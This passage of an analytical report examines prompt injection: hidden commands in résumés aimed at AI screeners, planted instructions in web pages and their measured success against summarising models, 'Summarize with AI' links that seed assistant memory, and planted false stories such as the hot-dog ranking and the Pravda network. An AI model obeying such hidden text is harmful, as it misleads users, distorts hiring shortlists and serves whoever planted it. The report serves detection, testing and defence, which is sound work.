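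The buyer should repeat the whole test whenever the vendor changes the model, the prompt or the text extraction. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a similar practice for Gmail and Docs, where Google simulates attacks with and without each new defence. The old planted texts will show whether an update has broken something that used to work. But as tairc points out in *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, passing a fixed set doesn't establish broad resistance, so each round should also include texts that the vendor has never seen.

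## Deciding what to do about an applicant who hid text

Recruiters have no common practice for handling applicants who hide text in their résumés. Some reject them immediately, some phone them, and some doubt that the text matters.

### What applicants and recruiters report

Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, added instructions for AI screens to his résumé and uploaded it to the job site Indeed. Within days he had five interview invitations, according to The Star, but at least one recruiter then found the instructions and rejected him. A graduate in the same article says she got one interview from about 60 ordinary applications, then six from about 30 more with hidden text. A medical business hired her.

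Natalie Park, who recruits for the e-commerce company Commercetools, finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the applicants because she wants people who present themselves honestly. Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, instead called Tom Oliver, an applicant who had hidden text. Taylor describes the conversation as "a bit of an apology, a bit of a laugh". Oliver didn't get the job. Taylor says some managers consider the trick ingenious, while others consider it deceitful.

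Park's response may be the usual one. Mike Peditto, a recruiter quoted in *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* (Rumage, 2025), says the recruiters he has talked to almost always eliminate people who hide text. Max Leaming, who heads data science at ManpowerGroup, is more forgiving. In *Can AI 'prompt-injections' actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025), he says he wouldn't call any of it malicious. He also says the applicant may not have added the text, because recruiters and résumé-sending services have a motive to do it too.

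Nathalia Aryani, a human resources director at the property company Terra Vista, doubts that hidden text helps applicants much. She says in a report by People Matters, a trade publication, that recruiters often read applications in batches and may stop once they have enough suitable people. Stopping early makes hidden text less useful only if the recruiter reads applications in order of arrival. If the recruiter starts at the top of a ranked list, stopping early makes a high score matter more, because nobody opens the applications further down.

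### Why these stories can't show whether it works

Razak doesn't report how many invitations the same résumé brought without the instructions. He had also just uploaded it to a large job site, which could have produced five invitations by itself.

The graduate at least has numbers from before and after. If the hidden text made no difference, six or more of her seven interviews would fall in the second group by chance in only about one in 200 such job searches. But she may also have changed other things, such as the kind of job she applied for, and employers may have been hiring more by then. Reporters also look for striking stories. If 1,000 applicants with similar histories tried a trick that did nothing, about five would see a jump this large, and those five would be the most likely to talk about it.

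Recruiters' stories have the opposite weakness, because recruiters know only about the hidden text they caught. Taylor found Oliver's line only because he turned all the type in the résumé black. Peditto says he can't think of a legitimate tracking system that a hidden command would fool, but a recruiter wouldn't hear of a case that nobody noticed. Leaming calls the odds of success "incredibly slim", yet his company has discovered some commands only after they got through.

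The stories are better evidence of how people react to hidden text than of what it does to a score.

### Whether hiding text is wrong

Hidden text counts against an applicant whether or not it works. Someone who hides a claim wants the employer's software to act on it but isn't willing to put it where a recruiter could question it. Other applicants lose out, since a shortlist has limited places. In the ranking experiments, hidden text helped when one applicant used it and stopped helping when most did, so anyone who gains from it depends on others not using it. The deception looks worse when the job depends on trust. Paul Lee, who runs the captioning company InnoCaption, found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance post.

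Razak's defence is that recruiters use AI to read applications: "If it's OK for them, then surely it's OK for me." Dodds also describes job seekers' anger at companies that use AI to analyse applications but tell candidates not to use it to write them. A stronger version of the argument is that an employer that makes people compete for a job owes them a reasonable judgement, and some AI screens don't provide one. When three models labelled the same candidates, all three agreed only about a fifth of the time. On this view, the applicant has improved his odds in an arbitrary process he didn't choose, without taking a place that someone else deserved.

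But even if screening is a lottery, hiding text is unfair to the other applicants, who lose out instead of the employer who chose the machine. Razak's comparison is a better defence of using AI openly. Jana Procházková, a human resources director at the Prague software company Applifting, encourages applicants to use AI as a tool but considers gaming the screen "something different", according to Expats.cz's *Job seekers in Czechia are hiding secret AI prompts in their CVs* (2026).

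Another view is that the hiring process is at fault. If a line of white text can determine who gets an interview, the screen isn't reliable enough to use for that decision, and punishing the applicants who get caught won't fix it. Sarah Franklin, who runs the HR software company Lattice, says many candidates see recruitment as a "black box", which encourages them to experiment.

Peditto answers that a person still reads the résumé and decides. This offers some protection, since recruiters look more closely when a CV doesn't match the AI's assessment, according to Ondřej Šebela, head of the Czech recruitment company Talentiq. But a recruiter who reads only the shortlist will never see an applicant who lost a place on it to someone who hid text.

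The applicant and the employer can both be at fault. The employer has good reason to fix an unreliable screen, but its unreliability is a poor excuse for hiding text to take another applicant's place.

What the text contains also matters. An invented skill is a lie, and an employer has no reason to treat it more leniently because it was hidden. Hiding a skill the applicant really has doesn't mislead anyone about their ability, although the concealment may still count against them. A command to the AI contains no fact the employer can check and is meant only to override the employer's judgement.

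### What happens with 10,000 applicants

If a company ran the rule-based detector from Zhang and colleagues on 10,000 applications, it would flag about 119 résumés, at the rates they found in the applicant-matching product. About 17 of these would be false alarms, mostly harmless formatting. Of the other 102, about 11 would contain commands and 91 would contain hidden skills and similar material.

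An unknown number of the 102 real cases would come from people who didn't know the text was there.

The table is based on two invented assumptions, that the company shortlists 5% of applicants and that the flagged ones are as well qualified as the rest.

| What the company does | Résumés a person checks | Effect on the 17 false alarms | Effect on the 102 real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every flagged résumé | None | All 17 fail, including about one who belonged on the shortlist | All 102 fail, including about five who qualified on their visible text |
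| Has a person review every flag | 119 | Most continue | The reviewer decides |
| Strips the hidden text and scores the rest | None | All compete on the visible page | All compete on the visible page, without a penalty |
| Strips the text, then questions those who make the shortlist | About 6 | About one has to answer a question | About five have to explain |

With automatic rejection, an honest applicant whose résumé template triggers the detector could be rejected by every employer that uses the same detector, without learning why. The harm looks small at a single employer because most of the 17 honest applicants would have failed anyway.

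The errors could also fall more heavily on some groups. In the matching product, the detector flagged 1.29% of résumés from Asia, 1.23% from Europe and 1.01% from North America. These differences are small, and Zhang and colleagues advise interpreting them with caution. Their paper doesn't give false alarm rates by region, and an employer would need those before rejecting people automatically.

Reviewing all 119 flagged résumés at five minutes each takes about ten hours. The company could reduce the work by running a second detector, the page comparison, on them for about $1.60. It would probably confirm about 78 of the flags. The study's hand check found no false alarms where both detectors agreed, so nearly all of the 17 false alarms should be among the other 41. A reviewer can usually tell a decorative footer from a list of skills, but someone has to ask, as Taylor did, to find out who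 put the list there.

Stripping the hidden text doesn't require anyone to judge intent. But the rule-based detector would miss about seven real cases that the page comparison can find, and the hidden text in those would still count in the screening. Stripping also ignores what the text may reveal about an applicant's honesty.

The option in the last row of the table addresses that objection with little extra work. The six or so flagged applicants who reach the shortlist got there on their visible text, so the company can ask whether they knew about the hidden text and have them demonstrate any skill it listed. The company might still reject someone who knowingly hid a command in an application for a compliance job. At the 10% rate that ManpowerGroup reports, the company would have 1,000 flagged résumés but only about 50 people to question.

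Applicants should know the rule in advance. Daniel Chait, who runs Greenhouse, told Dodds that very few companies have guidelines on how job seekers may use AI. A company could add one sentence to its job advertisement saying that the software removes hidden text and that the company may ask about it.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, treats recruitment systems as high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives automated job matching and ranking tools as an example. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that analyse and filter applications.

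Even if a recruiter makes the final decision, a tool may be high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines if its output heavily influences which candidates advance (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to finish them by the end of 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* describes exceptions for narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks and improvements to work that a person has already completed. A program that only strips hidden text might qualify for an exception, but a detector that rejects people probably would not.

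The Act's *Article 15*, published on the European Commission's website, also requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, developers must include measures against inputs designed to make a model err. A hidden command seems to fit this description. A hidden list of false skills is a less clear case, because a vendor could argue that the model worked properly on false information. A regulator could answer that the system is vulnerable because it reads text no person can see.

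Article 15 doesn't specify how much resistance is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's robustness and cybersecurity provisions. Technical standards should eventually supply some of the detail, but only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). Vendors will at least have to state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use.

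These duties don't apply to recruitment systems until 2 December 2027, the date set by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). If a screen is already on the market by then, the Act will cover it only once its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore use an older screen for years without having to meet these duties. Replacing the underlying language model might count as a significant change, so a buyer should ask whether the vendor plans to do so.

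The maximum fine for most breaches by vendors and employers is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an unofficial digest. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on high-risk systems of this kind. An employer that rejects someone over hidden text should therefore keep the original file, the flagged passage and the name of the person who decided.

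New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit and notify applicants, but it doesn't require a test for planted text. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day, but a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found the enforcement weak. Mills also reports that Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, so an employer there couldn't escape such a claim by blaming its detector.

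The best-known American court case is about discrimination rather than hidden text. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age.

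On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday also says that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age group. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, according to Mills. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated, but employers can already see that a vendor may blame the customer's settings and that they will need records of which applicants the software scored.

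Published legal advice on hidden text focuses on prevention. *AI Prompt Injections*, by the American law firm Mintz, tells employers to inspect files for hidden content, ask vendors about their defences, test their tools regularly and keep records. It calls meaningful human review the most important safeguard.

Mintz's main example is a case in which a Brazilian court fined two lawyers for hiding a command to the court's AI in a petition. The case shows that a court may treat hidden text as misconduct, but it is a poor guide to punishing applicants, because lawyers owe a court duties that job seekers don't owe an employer. Mintz recommends training HR staff on when to escalate a suspicious file, but doesn't recommend automatically rejecting the applicant.

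## Checking AI summaries of web pages for planted instructions

Commands addressed to a language model appear on about eight web pages per million, compared with 700 résumés per million at hireEZ. Applicants hide them to get a better rating, while most website owners who plant them want to spoil the model's output or keep AI systems away from their content.

### How many pages contain instructions

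Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. That half covers 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. They then reviewed the matches, many of them in groups, to separate real instructions from tutorials and articles that only discuss them. This left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

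An instruction added to a site's settings may appear on every page, so the affected hosts had an average of 34 pages each with planted instructions. About 11 hosts per million were affected.

Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, supplied another 3,312 instructions. These instructions can't be used to estimate the rate because the researchers found them by searching for known phrases. The combined collection has 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

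Most planted instructions use stock wordings. The researchers grouped texts that differ only in details such as a name or a number, and 54 of the resulting 363 templates account for 95% of cases. The most common template, a request for the model to generate random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts. But four of the ten most common templates each come from a single host, which means a few owners with many pages account for much of the repetition.

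About 99% of the instructions tell the model to abandon its current task. The figure is this high partly because many of the phrases on the search list were of that kind. The search would probably have missed a polite request to mention a product, as well as most instructions in other languages. The true rate is therefore higher than eight pages per million, by an unknown amount.

The study also does not show whether the practice is growing. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then. The rest gained one during the year, but the researchers traced back only pages that still had an instruction in October 2025, so they missed pages whose owners had removed one. Removal is common, with 34% of the instructions in the pages' visible or hidden HTML elements gone by January 2026, in some cases because a job advertisement had closed.

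### Who places them and why

Site operators placed 81% of the instructions found in Common Crawl. People who post material on someone else's platform, such as job advertisements, placed 18%, and people writing comments or forum posts placed 2%. Comments still matter for tools that summarise discussions, because they were the source of instructions on 81 of the 285 hosts.

The table gives the aims of all 15,387 instructions. The shares add up to more than 100% because some instructions have several aims.

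| Aim | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the output, mostly with nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Keep content or personal details out of AI systems | 4,093 | 27% |
| Expose visitors that are really AI programs | 3,096 | 20% |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Improve the reputation of a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | 0.1% |

Planted instructions meant to improve a reputation pose the greatest risk to people who rely on summaries, because when they work, the summary looks normal but contains a false recommendation. These instructions appeared on 1,257 pages. Even if all of those pages came from Common Crawl, the rate would be only about one page per million.

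The largest group was 1,040 instructions promoting a product or other content, on 35 hosts. The 502 instructions demanding a positive review were spread more widely, across 85 hosts. Another 542 instructions were to cite the page as an authority, and nearly all of them were on one host.

Some promotional instructions are visible on the page. While researching an August 2026 article on hidden prompts, Search Engine Journal came across a security blog's summary of research on prompt injection. The summary's reference list ended with an instruction, in ordinary type, for any AI reading the page to recommend a book.

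A reader's exposure depends on which sites the tool visits. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of planted instructions among the 10,000 most popular sites and the highest rates among sites ranked between 100,000th and millionth. Shopping sites and job boards had higher rates even among some of the more popular sites. Someone who summarises articles from large newspapers is probably less exposed than someone comparing products from small shops.

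### What happened when models summarised the pages

To measure the effect, the researchers picked 100 different instructions at random, each with a page that contained it. They asked 13 models to summarise every page in each of the four formats described earlier, for a total of 5,200 trials, and read all the results themselves. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

| Format | Instruction followed | Model failed to give a usable answer | Instruction followed, failures excluded |
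|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Many failures occurred because HTML and raw responses were too long for some models, so the researchers warn that low rates in these formats don't prove resistance. But the last column shows that failures explain little of the gap, and snapshots had a low rate even with few failures.

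Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, shows how converting a web page to plain text removes the clues that a passage is hidden. He published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants, then converted it. Two disappeared because the software discards programmers' comments and picture descriptions. The other four looked just like the text about collection days, although three of them had been invisible on the page.

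Format can also determine whether an instruction reaches the model at all. About half of the 15,387 instructions were in response headers, which a tool that extracts only a page's text never passes on. A snapshot may also leave out some hidden text. The study doesn't report how many of the 100 instructions survived in each format, so the plain-text figure may be higher than 3.9% if only instructions that reached the model are counted.

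Small models followed 8% of the planted instructions in plain text, while larger and commercial models followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. The two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, pointed out the planted instruction in 25% of their trials, compared with 5% for the small models. In six trials, a model pointed out the instruction and followed it anyway, so a summary that warns of a planted instruction may still be affected by it.

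If a tool summarises the plain text of a million randomly chosen web pages, about eight of those pages will contain a planted instruction. At a success rate of 3.9%, the expected number of altered summaries is 0.3. This estimate is rough because people don't read random pages and the test counted each wording once, however often it appears on the web. Most of the altered summaries would also be obvious, since a reader who asked about a page and got random numbers would know something had gone wrong.

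Instructions that researchers write for a test succeed much more often. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, made up web pages, hid an instruction in half of them and had two models summarise each page. Llama 4 Scout followed 41 of 140 instructions (29%) and Gemma 9B followed 22 (16%). In the example they publish, the hidden instruction was to write the summary in the style of a pirate.

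University of Turin researchers measured an even higher rate in AI reviews of academic papers, according to Search Engine Journal. They planted instructions in 100 real papers and gave the papers to ChatGPT and Gemini. Text that asked for a favourable review worked more than 98% of the time.

As with résumés, a model is more likely to follow a planted request that fits its task than an unrelated one. The low success rate on real web pages is therefore partly due to crude instructions, and could rise if website owners wrote better ones.

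### Google's scan and the problem of false alarms

Google published its own search of Common Crawl in April 2026. Software looked for typical phrases, a Gemini model judged whether each passage seemed out of place on its page, and people checked what remained. Google sorted the real instructions into these groups:

- harmless pranks, such as changing the assistant's tone
- guidance from owners who want summaries to include some context
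- promotion of a business over its competitors
- attempts to keep AI programs away, including a link to a page that never finishes loading
- attempts to steal data
- attempts to delete files on the user's computer

Google found that most of the instructions looked like pranks or experiments by individual website owners, and that the attempts at theft did not use the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

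The last two groups make up Google's malicious category, which grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The importance of this rise is hard to judge because Google gives no counts. A rise from 50 pages to 66 could easily be chance, but one from 500 to 660 could not, unless a single large site caused it. The starting number may well have been small, since Khodayari and colleagues found at most 170 instructions that tried to obtain secrets or run harmful commands. The 32% also excludes promotional instructions, which are the most likely to mislead someone reading a summary.

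Malicious cases have continued to appear. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. This attack can work only on an assistant that can spend money, which a simple summariser can't.

Both scans produced many false alarms. Google found that most of its first matches were harmless, typically research papers and security articles about prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues rejected 57% of their matches in Common Crawl.

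A phrase search is still quite a practical filter because it flags so few pages. The list of 3,963 phrases matched about 17 pages per million, and eight of those contained a real instruction. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of pages without planted instructions would raise about 1,000 false alarms per million. It might find disguised instructions that the phrase list misses, but a tool that refused to summarise any page it flagged would cause far more trouble than the instructions do. Blocking pages that match the phrase list would do narrower harm, since most of its false alarms are pages about AI security.

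### "Summarize with AI" links

Some websites now offer a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that some companies add a second request, for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in later conversations.

Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 different requests of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. All were real businesses, including health and financial services and one security vendor. Free software for making the buttons helps explain why so many companies used similar wording.

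These links avoid the defences against planted text in web pages, such as labelling outside material as untrusted, because the request arrives as the user's own message. They also have a different target, the assistant's memory. Many assistants save facts about their users for later conversations, so a company that adds to this memory may influence answers about other pages weeks afterwards.

Microsoft counted attempts. An attempt has an effect only if someone clicks the link, the assistant saves the instruction, and the saved instruction changes a later answer. Microsoft's report gives no figures for any of these steps. Microsoft says that results vary between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours people had reported in Copilot no longer occurred when its researchers tried them. The report's story of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions after a poisoned recommendation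 is invented.

A user can check for this by holding the pointer over the button, which usually displays the full link, including the request. Most assistants also have a settings page that lists saved memories, where the user can delete any that name a company as trusted or authoritative. To find affected staff, Microsoft suggests that employers search their email and web records for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

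### What has changed since the first tests

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIPIA, a benchmark that included the first large test of planted instructions in news summaries. The researchers inserted each of 75 instructions at the beginning, middle and end of 100 news articles, which made 22,500 tests per model. Across 25 models, an average of 20% of the instructions succeeded. The rates were about twice as high for the two models then behind ChatGPT.

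| Model | No defence | Article in an earlier message, with a warning | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39% | 18% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 37% | 22% | Not tested |
| Vicuna-13B | 21% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 21% | 8% | 0.4% |

Summaries were more vulnerable than questions about emails, web pages or tables. Yi and colleagues suggest this was because the article came last in the summary task, so nothing from the user followed the planted instruction. In the other tasks, the user's question came after the document. The first defence in the table reverses the summary task's order by putting the article in one message and the user's request in the next.

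Extra training almost eliminated the problem in the two open models. It left the smaller model's general ability unchanged but lowered the larger model's score on a standard test from 5.2 to 4.6 out of 10.

The benchmark also found that more capable models followed planted instructions more often, perhaps because they were better at following any instruction. That pattern no longer holds, since the smallest models were the most vulnerable in the tests on real web pages. How a developer trains a model now seems to matter more than how capable the model is. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which people attacked AI agents. Attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2, although the two had similar scores on a hard science test. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%.

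Current products also behave differently from those of 2024. In December of that year, the Guardian, a British newspaper, tested ChatGPT's new search function on a fake product page. heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search* reports that the page carried negative reviews of a camera and a request in hidden text for a positive assessment. ChatGPT followed the request. OpenAI did not comment on the specific case, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search found vulnerable to manipulation*.

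In later tests, live products have mostly resisted hidden instructions. Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection* reports that a hidden instruction in a real article had no effect when ChatGPT and Perplexity were asked to summarise it. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a broader test from June 2026. The testers invented a brand of earbuds and wrote a critical review page for each assistant. Each page contained a hidden instruction to call the earbuds the best available and to add a code unique to that page. If the code appeared in an answer, the assistant must have followed the hidden instruction.

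Server records showed that nine of the twelve assistants fetched their page. Of those, only Mistral's followed the instruction, adding the praise and the code to a summary that had just described the battery problems. Claude, Grok and Kimi warned the user about the hidden text. ChatGPT never fetched its page, so this test can't show whether the weakness the Guardian found still exists. Nearly all the assistants were tested only once, and one success in nine is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to nearly 50%.

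The same page's visible text included an unsupported claim that the battery fails after three months. Four of the eight assistants that answered from the page repeated this as fact. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found a similar contrast in compliance documents. Blunt commands to override the task succeeded 30% of the time on GPT-4o and never on the newer Claude Sonnet 5, while falsified content succeeded every time on GPT-4o.

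These results suggest that an obvious command is much less likely to work on a leading assistant than it was in 2023. They can't show how far the success rate has fallen from 39%, because the tests used different instructions, models and definitions of success. Carefully designed attacks still work on many models. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of AI agents, they succeeded 19.6% of the time on average and 41.9% of the time on the most vulnerable model.

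### No known case at a news service

There is no known documented case of a planted instruction changing a news publisher's or automated news service's summaries. The August 2026 timeline in Search Engine Journal covers academic papers, calendar invitations, résumés, summary buttons and a Connecticut court filing whose author the judge sanctioned, but it names no news publisher. Microsoft gives a hypothetical example of an assistant that favours one outlet's headlines because of a planted memory.

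The closest example to a real attempt is a page collected by Khodayari and colleagues. It includes an editor's note, seemingly a joke, with a request for AI content aggregators to prioritize a certain name in their feeds. Nothing indicates that any aggregator did so.

A planted instruction could work without being noticed, because readers see the summary but not the text the model received. Instructions can also come from people outside the newsroom, such as readers who comment on an article. A news summary service can avoid that risk by leaving the comments out.

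### Checking a tool that summarises pages

Someone who reads a summary before spending money or making a medical decision should look for its main claim on the page itself. A recommendation that is not in the page's visible text may come from hidden text, or the model may have made it up. In the earbuds test, Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot answered without fetching the page, and Copilot recommended a real product with a similar name.

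For a company that runs a summarising tool, reading a random sample of summaries is a poor way to find planted instructions. At eight pages per million, a reviewer who checks 1,000 summaries has less than a 1% chance of coming across even one affected page. The company will learn more from the following steps:

1. Pass on only the text that a reader would see. Khodayari and colleagues could establish the visibility of about 13,700 instructions, and only 236 of those were visible, so this step would have removed about 98% of them. Fold-out sections need an exception, because readers can open them.
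2. Keep headings and labels, and put the user's request after the page. Nobody has tested this exact combination, but each part has some support from the experiments above.
3. Search the incoming text for known phrases. When a page matches, have a person compare the summary with the page, since about half of the matches will be harmless.
4. Build test pages on the company's own website, as Search Engine World did, with a request for a harmless code word. Vary the wording and put it in both hidden and visible places. If the code word appears in none of 300 summaries, the tool probably follows fewer than 1% of similar requests.
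5. Compare the summaries of the test pages with summaries of the same pages without the planted text. A model can ignore an instruction and still do worse because of it. In *INFUSE*, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed only 8.4% of the attacks, but its score for completing the user's task fell from 75% to 53% when attacks were present.

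## Checking chatbot news answers for planted false stories

A false news story can reach a chatbot's answer without any hidden text or command, as the battery claim did in the earbuds test.

### One invented page

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing a page for his own website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account of what followed. In less than a day, ChatGPT was repeating the ranking, and so were Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews, the AI answers above Google's search results. Some answers noted that the page might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously.

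Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the story. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Claude may have been more discerning or may just have been slower to pick up the page, so its answer is weak evidence that it resists planted stories.

Despite the title of Schneier's post, the page almost certainly did not enter the models' training data, because a day is far too short to retrain a model. The chatbots must have found it by searching. That makes the error easier to correct, because a chatbot that searches can drop a false story as soon as better pages appear. A chatbot that learned the story in training may repeat it until the developer trains a new version.

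Publicity seems to have changed the hot dog answer without fixing the weakness behind it. When Gizmodo asked which tech journalists could eat the most hot dogs, Google's AI Overview replied that none was known for it. ChatGPT, when pressed for real data, traced the story to a single misleading source and linked to Germain's page. But The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reported on 24 February that the trick still worked on AI Overviews. Germain had also invented some traffic officers famous for hula-hooping. When the host of Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* searched for them while interviewing Germain, an AI Overview described them as real people.

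### Why a rival's page failed

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take Germain's title by publishing an article about a later contest in Paris, with herself as the winner, but the AI tool she asked still named Germain as champion.

In the Scientific American interview, Germain says his claim had more pages behind it by then. His BBC article had repeated it, although only to say that it was false, and so had several blogs. Germain had no competing pages on the hot dog question when he planted his claim, but Notopoulos had to compete with his. One failure can't confirm this explanation, but it fits the idea of a data void, a question with few reliable pages.

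A void also limits the harm, because when nobody has written about a question, often nobody asks it either. Gizmodo found that Google's record of searches for Germain's topic was a flat line. Questions are riskier when many people ask them but few independent writers have answered them. Gizmodo cites hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies that sell gold for retirement accounts, where the answers came from the companies' own press releases. Germain also found an AI answer that falsely called a brand of cannabis gummies free from side effects.

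These experiments don't establish a success rate, because writers rarely report a planted page that no chatbot repeated. The evidence on rates comes from audits, in which researchers ask chatbots about false stories already online.

### The Pravda network

Most of the audits are about Russian propaganda. The most disputed ones are about the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) collects several organisations' findings on the network. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, linked the sites to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the sites published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Yet one of the English-language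 sites averaged only 955 visitors a month.

The American Sunlight Project suspected that the articles were meant for AI models, because there were so many of them and so few people read them. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with a story so that language models will learn it in training or find it in a search. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a meeting of Russian officials that such stories could change AI worldwide. His boast is weak evidence that the tactic works, because people who run influence campaigns have a reason to exaggerate their results to whoever pays for them.

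NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It gave each chatbot three prompts per claim. One was neutral, one was worded as if the claim were true, and one was meant to elicit misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, NewsGuard counted 151 (34%) as repeating the claim, 82 (18%) as non-responses and 217 (48%) as debunking it.

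The 34% doesn't measure the risk for someone who asks a neutral question, because the set included 150 malicious prompts, almost as many as there were false answers, and NewsGuard doesn't break the results down by type of prompt. NewsGuard also counts an answer as false if it repeats the claim with a warning. According to BHRRC's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*, chatbots in an earlier NewsGuard audit repeated false Russian stories without a disclaimer in 152 of 570 answers (27%) and with one in another 29. Counting those 29 raises the rate to 32%.

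The 34% also doesn't measure the network's influence. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda article, and some of those were debunks, so at least 95 of the 151 false answers did not link to one. Some of these may still have come from Pravda, because two of the ten chatbots don't cite sources. But the network copies its stories from Russian state media and other outlets, and a chatbot could have found them there. NewsGuard says all 3.6 million articles are now part of the output of Western AI systems, although it found links to 92 of them in its audit.

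### A third of the answers or one in twenty

Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 yes-or-no questions to four chatbots, with four separate runs of each chatbot from Manchester and four from Bern. They took five of the questions from NewsGuard's report and wrote three about well-known claims that the press had widely debunked. The other five were about details that appeared only in Pravda stories.

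| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| False claims | 15 | 13 |
| Style of question | Neutral, leading and malicious | Neutral |
| What counts as repeating a claim | Stating it, with or without a warning | Confirming it |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated the claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda | 12% | 8% |

The two studies found nearly the same rate of chatbots linking to Pravda but different rates of chatbots repeating the claims. The three easy questions explain little of that difference. NewsGuard's five questions produced 160 of the 416 answers, so even if all 21 false answers had come from them, the rate would have been only 13%.

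The wording of the questions probably explains more of the difference between the results. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots accepted that he had. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had done so. But wording doesn't explain everything, because when NewsGuard asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four chatbots still repeated the story as fact. The choice of chatbots must matter too, since NewsGuard's ten included smaller products such as Inflection's Pi. Developers may also have changed their products between the tests. In November, the Australian university UTS (2025) published a quick retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed both stories.

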